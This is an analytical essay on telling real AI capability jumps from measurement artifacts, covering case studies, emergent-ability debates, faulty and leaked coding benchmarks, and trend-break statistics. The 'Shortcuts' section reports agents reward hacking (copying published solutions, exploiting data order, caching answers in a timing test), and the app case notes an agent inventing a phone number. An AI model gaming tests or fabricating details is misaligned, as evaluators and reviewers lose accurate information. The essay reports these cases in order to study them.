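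Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their coauthors for predictions. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, which didn't happen. Recording predictions beforehand takes little effort and makes it harder for people to convince themselves afterwards that they expected the result all along.

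A failure in a case study has the same limits as a success. On their own, two rejections out of two are compatible with any success rate up to about 78%. The low scores and detailed logs are much better evidence that the agents were far from the standard. But the judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also didn't grade a six-day attempt by a person, so we don't know how many researchers would have passed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they released reviews and other materials so others could check their interpretation.

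The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days instead of leaving much of it unspent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

The compiler and the rejected papers are consistent results, because the compiler agents could run a test to learn whether a change had worked, while the research agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing. The same team had earlier seen a similar OpenClaw agent, using the older Opus 4.6, build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Together, these cases suggest that models reached the threshold for long engineering jobs well before the one for open-ended research, although two research questions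 are too few to be confident.

### A checklist for case studies

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every test they surveyed left out something important, such as a record of human interventions or public logs. For claims about capability thresholds, six questions matter most:

- Did an earlier model attempt the same task, with the same harness and budget?
- How many attempts did each model make, including trial runs and abandoned ones?
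- What did people contribute before and during the work?
- Who checked the result, and did they have a stake in it?
- How much similar code or text had the model probably seen in training?
- How well did the result hold up once people used it?

Training data is the hardest of these to investigate. Carlini's agents couldn't download a compiler, but Claude had almost certainly seen the code of several in training, so the project could be a poor guide to how it would do on work with no public precedent. Comparing models on the same task helps with this problem too. Opus 4.5 would have seen much of the same code, so training data probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 did better.

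Official approval does not replace checking the quality of the delivered work. Apple accepted the iPhone app even though its sound switch did nothing and its screenshots had obvious formatting errors. The agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which the researchers discovered only in the logs. A second account of a project does not count as independent verification either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* retells Sumner's story but gives the number of compiler errors as about 1,600, while he reported 16,000.

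| | C compiler | Bun port | Unpublished task | NeurIPS questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Yes, conditions unclear | None reported | Yes, Opus 4.6 | No |
| Attempts | Unclear | One, with several false starts | Unclear | Two pilots, two main runs, one rerun |
| Human help | Tests and harness | Guide, existing tests, constant supervision | Unclear | A bug fix, an extra day, a request for clearer writing |
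| Main judge | Carlini, then outside readers of the code | Test suite and Bun's team, then users | Outside testers | Authors of the original papers |
| Similar material in training | Almost certainly | Probably the Zig version, but not the Rust one | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Quality | Not a replacement for GCC | In wide use, 19 known regressions | Four of five insights | Both papers rejected |

An experimenter can run an earlier model as well without doubling the cost, either by stopping it once it has clearly stalled or by giving both models only a small but difficult part of the job. For the compiler, that part might be the stage at which Opus 4.5 failed. Carlini could start both models from the same half-finished compiler, with the GCC comparison program already in place, and see how many more kernel files each one gets to compile for $1,000.

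## When a benchmark score jumps, has the model changed or only the measurement?

Benchmarks avoid one weakness of case studies because every model attempts the same tasks. But a sudden rise in a score can come from the scoring rule, a faulty test or a leaked answer, and a large real gain in capability can leave the score almost unchanged.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about misleading jumps when they compared models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and listed dozens of examples. On an arithmetic test with two- and three-digit numbers, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

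These jumps were hard to foresee. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the model's design might be the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, later did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, the words, word fragments or digits that a model produces one at a time, and the model gets each one right with probability p. Under exact-match scoring, the model earns a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, its expected score is pᴸ, the same compounding that makes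 long tasks fail. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, four invented models might compare like this:

| Model | Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 3 | 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 33% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the last, but the exact-match score rises by 1 point, then 7, then 25. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 50 questions, model 2 has about a 60% chance of getting none right, so a researcher could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all.

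Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication and addition problems. Exact-match scores jumped on the longer answers. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact match.

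More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Errors don't compound in multiple choice, but it has a cut-off, because a model gets credit only if it ranks the right option first. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the best wrong option 33%, and a slightly better model reverses those figures. The first model scores zero on that question and the second scores one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states the general rule that a benchmark measures how often a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. If the questions are all about equally hard, the scores on many of them will cross that threshold together.

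This argument about step changes doesn't make exact match a bad measure of usefulness. Someone who needs an invoice total has little use for a number with four of its five digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they don't claim that real emergence is impossible.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, warning that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were improving at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this account was incomplete, partly because it doesn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance.

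*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives stronger evidence that some thresholds are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. They compared each model's benchmark results with its *training loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. On eight of 12 benchmarks, results improved smoothly as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On these, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

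Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which has no cut-off. The result was less clear with the Brier score, a measure of prediction error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some jumps disappear. The score improved faster below the threshold, but it had already been improving above it. Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better answers. For example, a model that guesses one of four options at random, with complete confidence, has an average error of 1.5. If it gave each option 25% instead, its error would halve to 0.75, although it would be no better at picking the correct option.

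Performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so these results show a bend in the curve more than a vertical jump. The 2.2 figure applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Even so, the scoring method can't explain why the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell that far.

Chance during training can make scores change more sharply from one model size to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes repeatedly training models of the same size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. When tested on longer numbers, the models at many sizes fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Someone who trains only one model at each size will therefore see a leap if one model lands in the worse group and the next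 lands in the better one, but a smooth curve if both land in the same group.

A follow-up paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), found a possible mechanism by examining ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a particular task. The largest model had 410 million parameters, less than 1/400 the size of GPT-3, so the finding may not apply to frontier models.

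According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous scores and inside models during training. Researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model until someone has also checked a score that gives partial credit.

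These experiments compare models that researchers built in the same way. But two successive commercial models may differ in size, training data and later training at once, so even if a jump remains after the metric is changed, we wouldn't know which of these differences caused it.

### How saturation hides a gain

Many coding benchmarks are still all-or-nothing. On SWE-bench Verified, a model gets credit for a problem only if its code passes every test. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three software engineers check each candidate problem and then choosing 500. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which made OpenAI wonder whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

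OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI reviewed only problems that were hard for o3. But if good code can't pass any of the 82, a model can't legitimately score above 83.6%.

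Faulty problems can make a large gain look small. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1, a gain of about 19 problems. If neither model passed any of the 82 faulty problems, GPT-5.1 had only about 37 sound problems left to solve, and GPT-5.2 solved about half of them.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives another sign of saturation. In a dataset that ended in March, the top five coding models scored within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but were spread across 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models with nearly identical coding scores can therefore differ substantially on other tests. The wider spread doesn't prove that their coding ability differed, since science questions test other skills.

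A benchmark can lose much of its power to separate models long before the top score reaches 100%. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, an essay by a programmer who runs many such tests, examines DeepSWE, a benchmark of about 100 pass-or-fail tasks. On most tasks, the best models succeeded in all four attempts or in none, so the few remaining tasks determined their ranking. Swapping a few tasks could put Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, which had appeared much better. If 90 of 100 tasks are either trivial or hopeless for current models, a new model that solves eight of the other ten would score only four points higher than a predecessor that solved four.

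Random variation makes small gains even harder to interpret. One of the programmer's own tests asked agents to speed up some code. Repeated runs of GPT-5.5 at a single setting typically differed by more than the gap between the best and worst averages across all the GPT models and settings compared.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training. The problems come from open-source projects, so the original fixes are online. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced one fix exactly from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled a problem's description and solution from its identification number alone. OpenAI competes with the makers of Claude and Gemini, but it published the same finding about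 its own model.

Leaks are especially misleading when a test is faulty. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name. A model that writes a correct solution but gives the function another name will fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. The hardest problems on the benchmark can therefore become tests of memory, and a model with newer or more complete training data may seem to solve problems that its predecessor couldn't.

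This suggests that GPT-5.2's 3.7-point gain may reflect nothing but better recall. OpenAI says the model solved 31 problems that it had judged almost impossible, and in one case the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. If GPT-5.1 had solved only 12 of those 31, the difference would account for the entire improvement in the overall score. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for GPT-5.1, so it's unclear whether the gain came from better recall or from solving half of the sound problems that remained.

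OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming. The audit doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it didn't measure how many points the leaks had added to any model's score. But the evidence was good enough to stop treating differences of a few points as meaningful.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead because it had found fewer leaks there. By July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249.

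The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but part of this apparent step change must be suspect. A score of 80.3% leaves only 144 failures, fewer than the number of broken tasks on either count. At least 56 of the successes were therefore on tasks the agents' review found broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

A model can pass a broken task in several ways. Some tests were so weak that they accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Others were too strict, but a model could still pass them by guessing or remembering a detail that the instructions left out. Weak tests push scores up and overly strict ones push them down, so you can't tell from a count of broken tasks whether a particular model's score is too high or too low.

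Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, though. Even if models had failed all 249 at the start and passed them all at the end, that would add only 34 points. The other 23 would still have come from tasks the engineers hadn't judged broken. Some of those tasks may also have faults, since the engineers reviewed only what the filter had flagged, and better harnesses may have contributed. Still, it's hard to argue that models barely improved.

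### Shortcuts

*Reward hacking* means earning a score in a way the benchmark's designers didn't intend. It has become a bigger problem as benchmarks have given agents files, tools and internet access. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 traces, or records of what agents did, from 15 benchmarks. A language model examined each suspicious action and counted it as reward hacking only if it could show that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that the shortcut earned credit. Opening a hidden file without using it didn't count.

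The worst results came from Frontier Science, a set of research problems. Agents passed 494 of 960 attempts, but the audit found a shortcut in 331 of those passes, usually a solution copied from the published paper behind the problem. Counting those 331 as failures would lower the success rate from 51% to 17%. The rate without shortcuts could be higher than 17%, because some agents might have solved the problem anyway, or lower, because the audit missed nine of 38 copied answers in a sample that people checked by hand.

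Shortcuts were much less common on most other benchmarks. AutoLab was the exception, with shortcuts in two-thirds of a smaller set of 36 runs. No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and several had none. For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers deliberately chose suspicious traces, so those rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is overall.

Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut by subtracting an agent's score without the shortcut from its score with it. They had suitable comparisons for only five cases, with differences ranging from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from zero to one. The largest came from an evaluation that gave full marks to an empty submission. In another case, agents had to work out from data which variables caused which others, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method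 that exploited this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, which would look like a breakthrough in causal reasoning to someone who saw only the scores.

Some shortcuts look like competent work. One timing test used the same data for a practice run and the measured run, so an agent saved its answers from the first and looked them up in the second. Saving results is a normal programming technique, so the code would look fine to a reader who didn't know how the test worked.

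A shortcut that has always been in a benchmark can still cause a sudden jump in scores, because a newer model may be the first to find it. The model has then changed, but the higher score reflects a different ability from the one the benchmark was meant to measure. For example, a higher score on Frontier Science might come from better searching, when the designers wanted to measure scientific reasoning. The remedy is to close the shortcut and retest both the old and new models.

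### Does passing the tests mean the work is usable?

Even a sound test may check only whether code works. In early 2026, METR asked maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The patches came from 2024 and 2025 agents, which did not get the chance to respond to criticism that human contributors normally get.

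If maintainers rejected the same share of every model's passing patches, the benchmark would overstate usefulness but still show the right relative gains. But the share may differ between models. Suppose two models each pass 80% of the tests, but maintainers would accept half of the older model's passing patches and three-quarters of the newer one's. The share of usable patches would rise from 40% to 60% while the benchmark score stayed the same. A change like this might help explain why programmers noticed a bigger improvement in late 2025 than the scores suggested, but nobody has shown that it happened.

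Benchmark results can also differ from users' experience even when the benchmarks seem to measure the right thing. The programmer who examined DeepSWE found two benchmarks on which Claude models were much better than GPT models at rejecting false information or not making things up. But in real debugging, the programmer found that Opus 4.8 invented bad explanations more often than GPT-5.5, and everyone in a small group of other users agreed. The programmer suspects that the benchmarks measure a different kind of error, but hasn't run experiments to check.

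### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a project would accept an agent's work. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and makes its own model, SWE-2. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, writing problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain. A solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

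The tasks deliberately leave some requirements unstated. If the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, an agent should fix both. It should also follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and write tests that catch real mistakes. Hidden requirements were one of the faults OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tests, but they are fair if a competent programmer could work them out. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation`, but a careful programmer would probably look for other copies of a bug. Cognition relies on maintainers to decide which requirements are fair, and some of their decisions will be debatable.

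Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, gives scores for eight models on the new version and the previous one.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
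| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

Opus 5.5 leads SWE-2 by 4.6 points on version 1.1 of the benchmark and by 21.6 points on version 2.0. The models are the same in both comparisons, so the size of the apparent gap depends on the test. If they had been successive models from one company, the improvement would have looked modest on version 1.1 and very large on version 2.0.

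Cognition has a commercial interest in which qualities the benchmark rewards. But its own model fell from third place to sixth, which we wouldn't expect from a test designed to favor the company.

The wider gap is hard to explain because several things changed between the two versions. The new tasks come from 55% more projects, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. They also have 43% more blocking criteria, but a rough calculation suggests that the compounding effect of these extra criteria isn't the main reason for the wider gap. If the new criteria were as easy as the old ones, and a score were the chance of meeting all of them independently, Opus 5.5 would have fallen to about 42% and SWE-2 to about 37%. SWE-2 did far worse than that, so it probably struggled with the larger tasks or the stricter standards.

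A team that mostly needs small, self-contained changes might therefore notice little difference between the two models, while one that hands over large changes with brief instructions could find only Opus 5.5 worth using.

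## How do researchers test for a break in the overall trend?

A jump on one benchmark is poor evidence about how fast AI is improving overall, because the gap between two models depends heavily on the test. To measure the overall pace, researchers combine many benchmarks, or many tasks of different lengths, into a single score for each model. They then plot the best scores against release dates and check whether the slope changes.

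The two main series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons, show no jump in late 2025, when many programmers reported a change. Anthropic's private version of the ECI bends in April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, but at the time the evidence for that bend came essentially from one model.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the ECI. Three of them work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

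score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

The next table applies the formula to the paper's capability estimates for three OpenAI models. The benchmarks are invented, and each has a slope of 4.

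| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 1) | Medium (D = 2) | Hard (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 92% | 17% | 0.4% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 99% | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.9% | 93% | 20% |

GPT-5 beats o1 by about 1 point on the easy benchmark, 18 on the medium one and 15 on the hard one. The difference in capability, C, is 0.37 units in every case, so researchers prefer to track C rather than any one score.

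The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose model P was tested only on the medium benchmark and scored 50%, while model Q was tested only on the hard one and scored 20%. Model R was tested on both, scoring 75% on the medium benchmark and 5% on the hard one. R's scores imply that the hard benchmark is about one unit more difficult than the medium one. P's score puts its capability equal to the medium benchmark's difficulty, and Q's score puts its capability about a third of a unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so Q is roughly two-thirds of a unit more capable than P.

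A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses the same method with newer data and larger numbers, with GPT-5 scoring 150.

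This calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume steady growth. The best models still improved quite steadily from 2023 to 2025, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The choice of benchmarks affected this figure only moderately. When the researchers repeated the fit with 100 random selections of benchmarks, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

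Whether growth looks steady depends on the scale. Nobody can check that a gain from 1.6 to 2.1 represents as much ability as a gain from 2.1 to 2.6. Stretching the upper end of the scale would turn a straight line into an upward curve without changing any model's rank. The best reason to trust the scale is that scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), which METR measures differently.

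### Fitting a line that can bend

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two joined straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models:

C = a + s₁t before the breakpoint τ, and
C = a + s₁τ + s₂(t − τ) after it.

Here t is the release date, and s₁ and s₂ are the rates of improvement before and after the breakpoint. The researchers use a program to find the breakpoint that fits the data best. They count an acceleration as detected if s₂ is at least twice s₁.

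Researchers tested this method on simulated data with a known answer. In a typical run, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over a decade, evaluated each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and doubled the rate of improvement from the start of 2027. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two or three months if improvement had accelerated across all models. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly quicker to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

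The method also found acceleration in invented data that contained none, on average 38% of the time and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. One likely reason is that it picks the breakpoint after seeing the data, so random variation at any of many points can be mistaken for a bend.

An alarm is therefore weak evidence by itself. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm should raise her estimate only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

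### The change in 2024

The method put the breakpoint for real models in April 2024. The rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below the level that counts as a detection. When the much sparser data from before 2023 was included, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024. Epoch AI later used data through December 2025 and found that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024. It estimated the newer pace at about 15 ECI points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before then.

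With such a high rate of false alarms, the ECI result alone would be weak evidence of an acceleration. But METR's original paper also reported a possible change in 2024, when the doubling time for time horizons seemed to fall from seven months to four. That is an acceleration of about 1.75 times, in a series that uses mostly different tasks. The two series cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent, but their agreement makes a real acceleration much more likely.

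The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The best-fitting breakpoint is several months too early for this explanation, but the method can't date a break precisely enough to rule it out.

A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress, so few people could have recognised the acceleration at the time. Users didn't necessarily notice it afterwards either. Many were less impressed by GPT-5 than they had been by GPT-4, although the estimated gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues warn that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few benchmark scores exist for it. They also suggest that users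 got the improvement more gradually because there were more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3. If they are right, the spacing of releases affects how large a jump feels, even when the total gain is the same.

### How METR estimates its trend

METR avoids having to infer how difficult its tasks are by timing skilled people on them. For each model, it then fits the curve

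P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR's unit is easier to interpret, since hours of work mean more to most people than index points, but its tasks are mainly about software.

METR next plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a doubling time of 196 days when the line starts in 2019, 131 days when it starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024. We would expect this pattern if progress had sped up. But a line that starts later is also fitted to fewer models, so each one has more influence on the slope.

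Each model's estimated horizon is also very uncertain, as Claude Opus 4.5's wide confidence interval showed. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends mostly on the long ones, which are scarce even in METR's enlarged suite.

The shortage has worsened as models have improved. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's series therefore can't confirm or refute the bend in Anthropic's index.

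### Was there a jump in late 2025?

Both series are precise enough for a rough check on the months when programmers noticed a change.

| Measure | From | To | Actual result | Prediction from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI | GPT-5, 7 August | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | Up 4.7 points | Up 5.2 points, at 15 a year |
| METR's 50% horizon | GPT-5, 7 August (214 min) | Opus 4.5, 24 November (320 min) | 320 min | 315 min (doubling every 196 days) |
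| | | | | 381 min (every 131 days) |
| | | | | 500 min (every 89 days) |

Neither measure shows a step change. The highest ECI rose slightly less than the trend predicts, and Opus 4.5 didn't set an ECI record because a Google DeepMind model already had a slightly higher score. Opus 4.5's horizon almost exactly matches METR's slowest trend and is well below what the pace since 2024 predicts.

This check has several weaknesses. The trends include the late-2025 models, so a jump in those months would have raised the prediction as well as the result. A fairer test would fit the trend only to models up to GPT-5. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's horizon also covers all three of METR's predictions. And an acceleration that began with Opus 4.5 would have had only 17 days to affect the ECI before GPT-5.2 came out, while in the tests on invented data even a doubling took two or three months to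 detect.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, at about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. Even on the fastest of the three trends, the horizon would have reached only about nine and a half hours. This is only a hint of an unusual gain, because METR corrected its fitting method between the two estimates and the margin of error at this length is very wide. But if there was an unusual gain that winter, METR's estimates fit February better than November.

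The overall frontier may also be the wrong comparison for an individual user. Someone who used only Claude would have compared Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was eight weeks older and scored four points lower on the ECI. At 15 points a year, the frontier would have moved only 2.3 points in that time, so this user could have experienced an above-trend improvement while the frontier stayed on trend. This doesn't mean that AI progress sped up, because Opus 4.5 was partly catching up with other companies' models and Sonnet models are cheaper than Opus models.

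The ECI may also miss some of the improvement in coding. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with the scores its formula predicts. Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Because the ECI combines both kinds of skill, it will understate how useful Claude is to programmers. But Sonnet 4.5 already had this coding advantage before the reported inflection point, so the advantage can explain why Opus 4.5 felt like a jump only if it grew from one model to the next. The ECI alone can't show whether it did.

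### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the company's version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public ECI score.

Anthropic fitted the two joined lines to its own record-setting models. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, instead of letting the program choose one. The later rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

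This range looks like disagreement about how much progress had sped up, but most of it is arithmetic. Suppose a new model lands d points above an old line that rises by s points a year. If the bend began T years earlier, the later line has to climb sT + d points in T years, and the slope ratio is

1 + d / (sT).

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year. With those numbers, the formula gives a ratio of new slope to old slope of 2.2 if the bend began at Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, and 3.6 if it began at Opus 4.6, 61 days before. The later start gives a higher ratio because the new line reaches the same height in less time. A ratio of 4.3 is therefore no stronger evidence of a break than a ratio of 1.86, and the distance above the old line is more informative.

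That distance has a wide margin of error. Anthropic estimated the margin by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview well. On the invented benchmarks above, which have a slope of 4, going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.18 units of capability, or nearly four months of progress. A few faulty questions could therefore hide much of a real gain or create the appearance of one.

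Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, because a different but equally reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look better or worse. The company used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which it acknowledges is also a selection. A developer probably tracks the skills it is trying to improve, which might inflate its own models' apparent progress. Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect in public data by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with those whose results they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

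When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, the slope ratio stayed fairly stable, but Anthropic also says in the card's conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly as it changed the data and methods. The direction of the bend is therefore probably more certain than its size. Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model seems to break the trend when it first comes out. This is a good test, but Anthropic doesn't report the result.

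The later system card for Claude Opus 4.8 provides a small check on whether the choice of benchmarks matters, because Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 in previous launches. On the smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, a gap of 4.2 points. Their earlier positions relative to the trend imply a gap of about 4.5 points. Using fewer evaluations therefore made little difference to this comparison, although the two sets probably overlap.

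### An outlier, a step change or a new pace?

One model above the line isn't enough to predict what will happen next. If Mythos Preview was an outlier, perhaps because the benchmarks happened to suit it, later record-setting models should return to the old line. If it was a step change, they should stay about six points above the line and improve at the old rate. If it was the start of a trend break, they should move further and further above the line. The table shows how far above the old line we would expect Anthropic's best model to be in each case. The last row assumes that the rate of improvement doubled from 7 April, the date of the system card.

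| What Mythos Preview was | 9 June, Claude Mythos 5 | Late July, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| An outlier | 0 points | 0 points |
| A step change | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| The start of a doubled pace | 8.1 points | 9.8 points |

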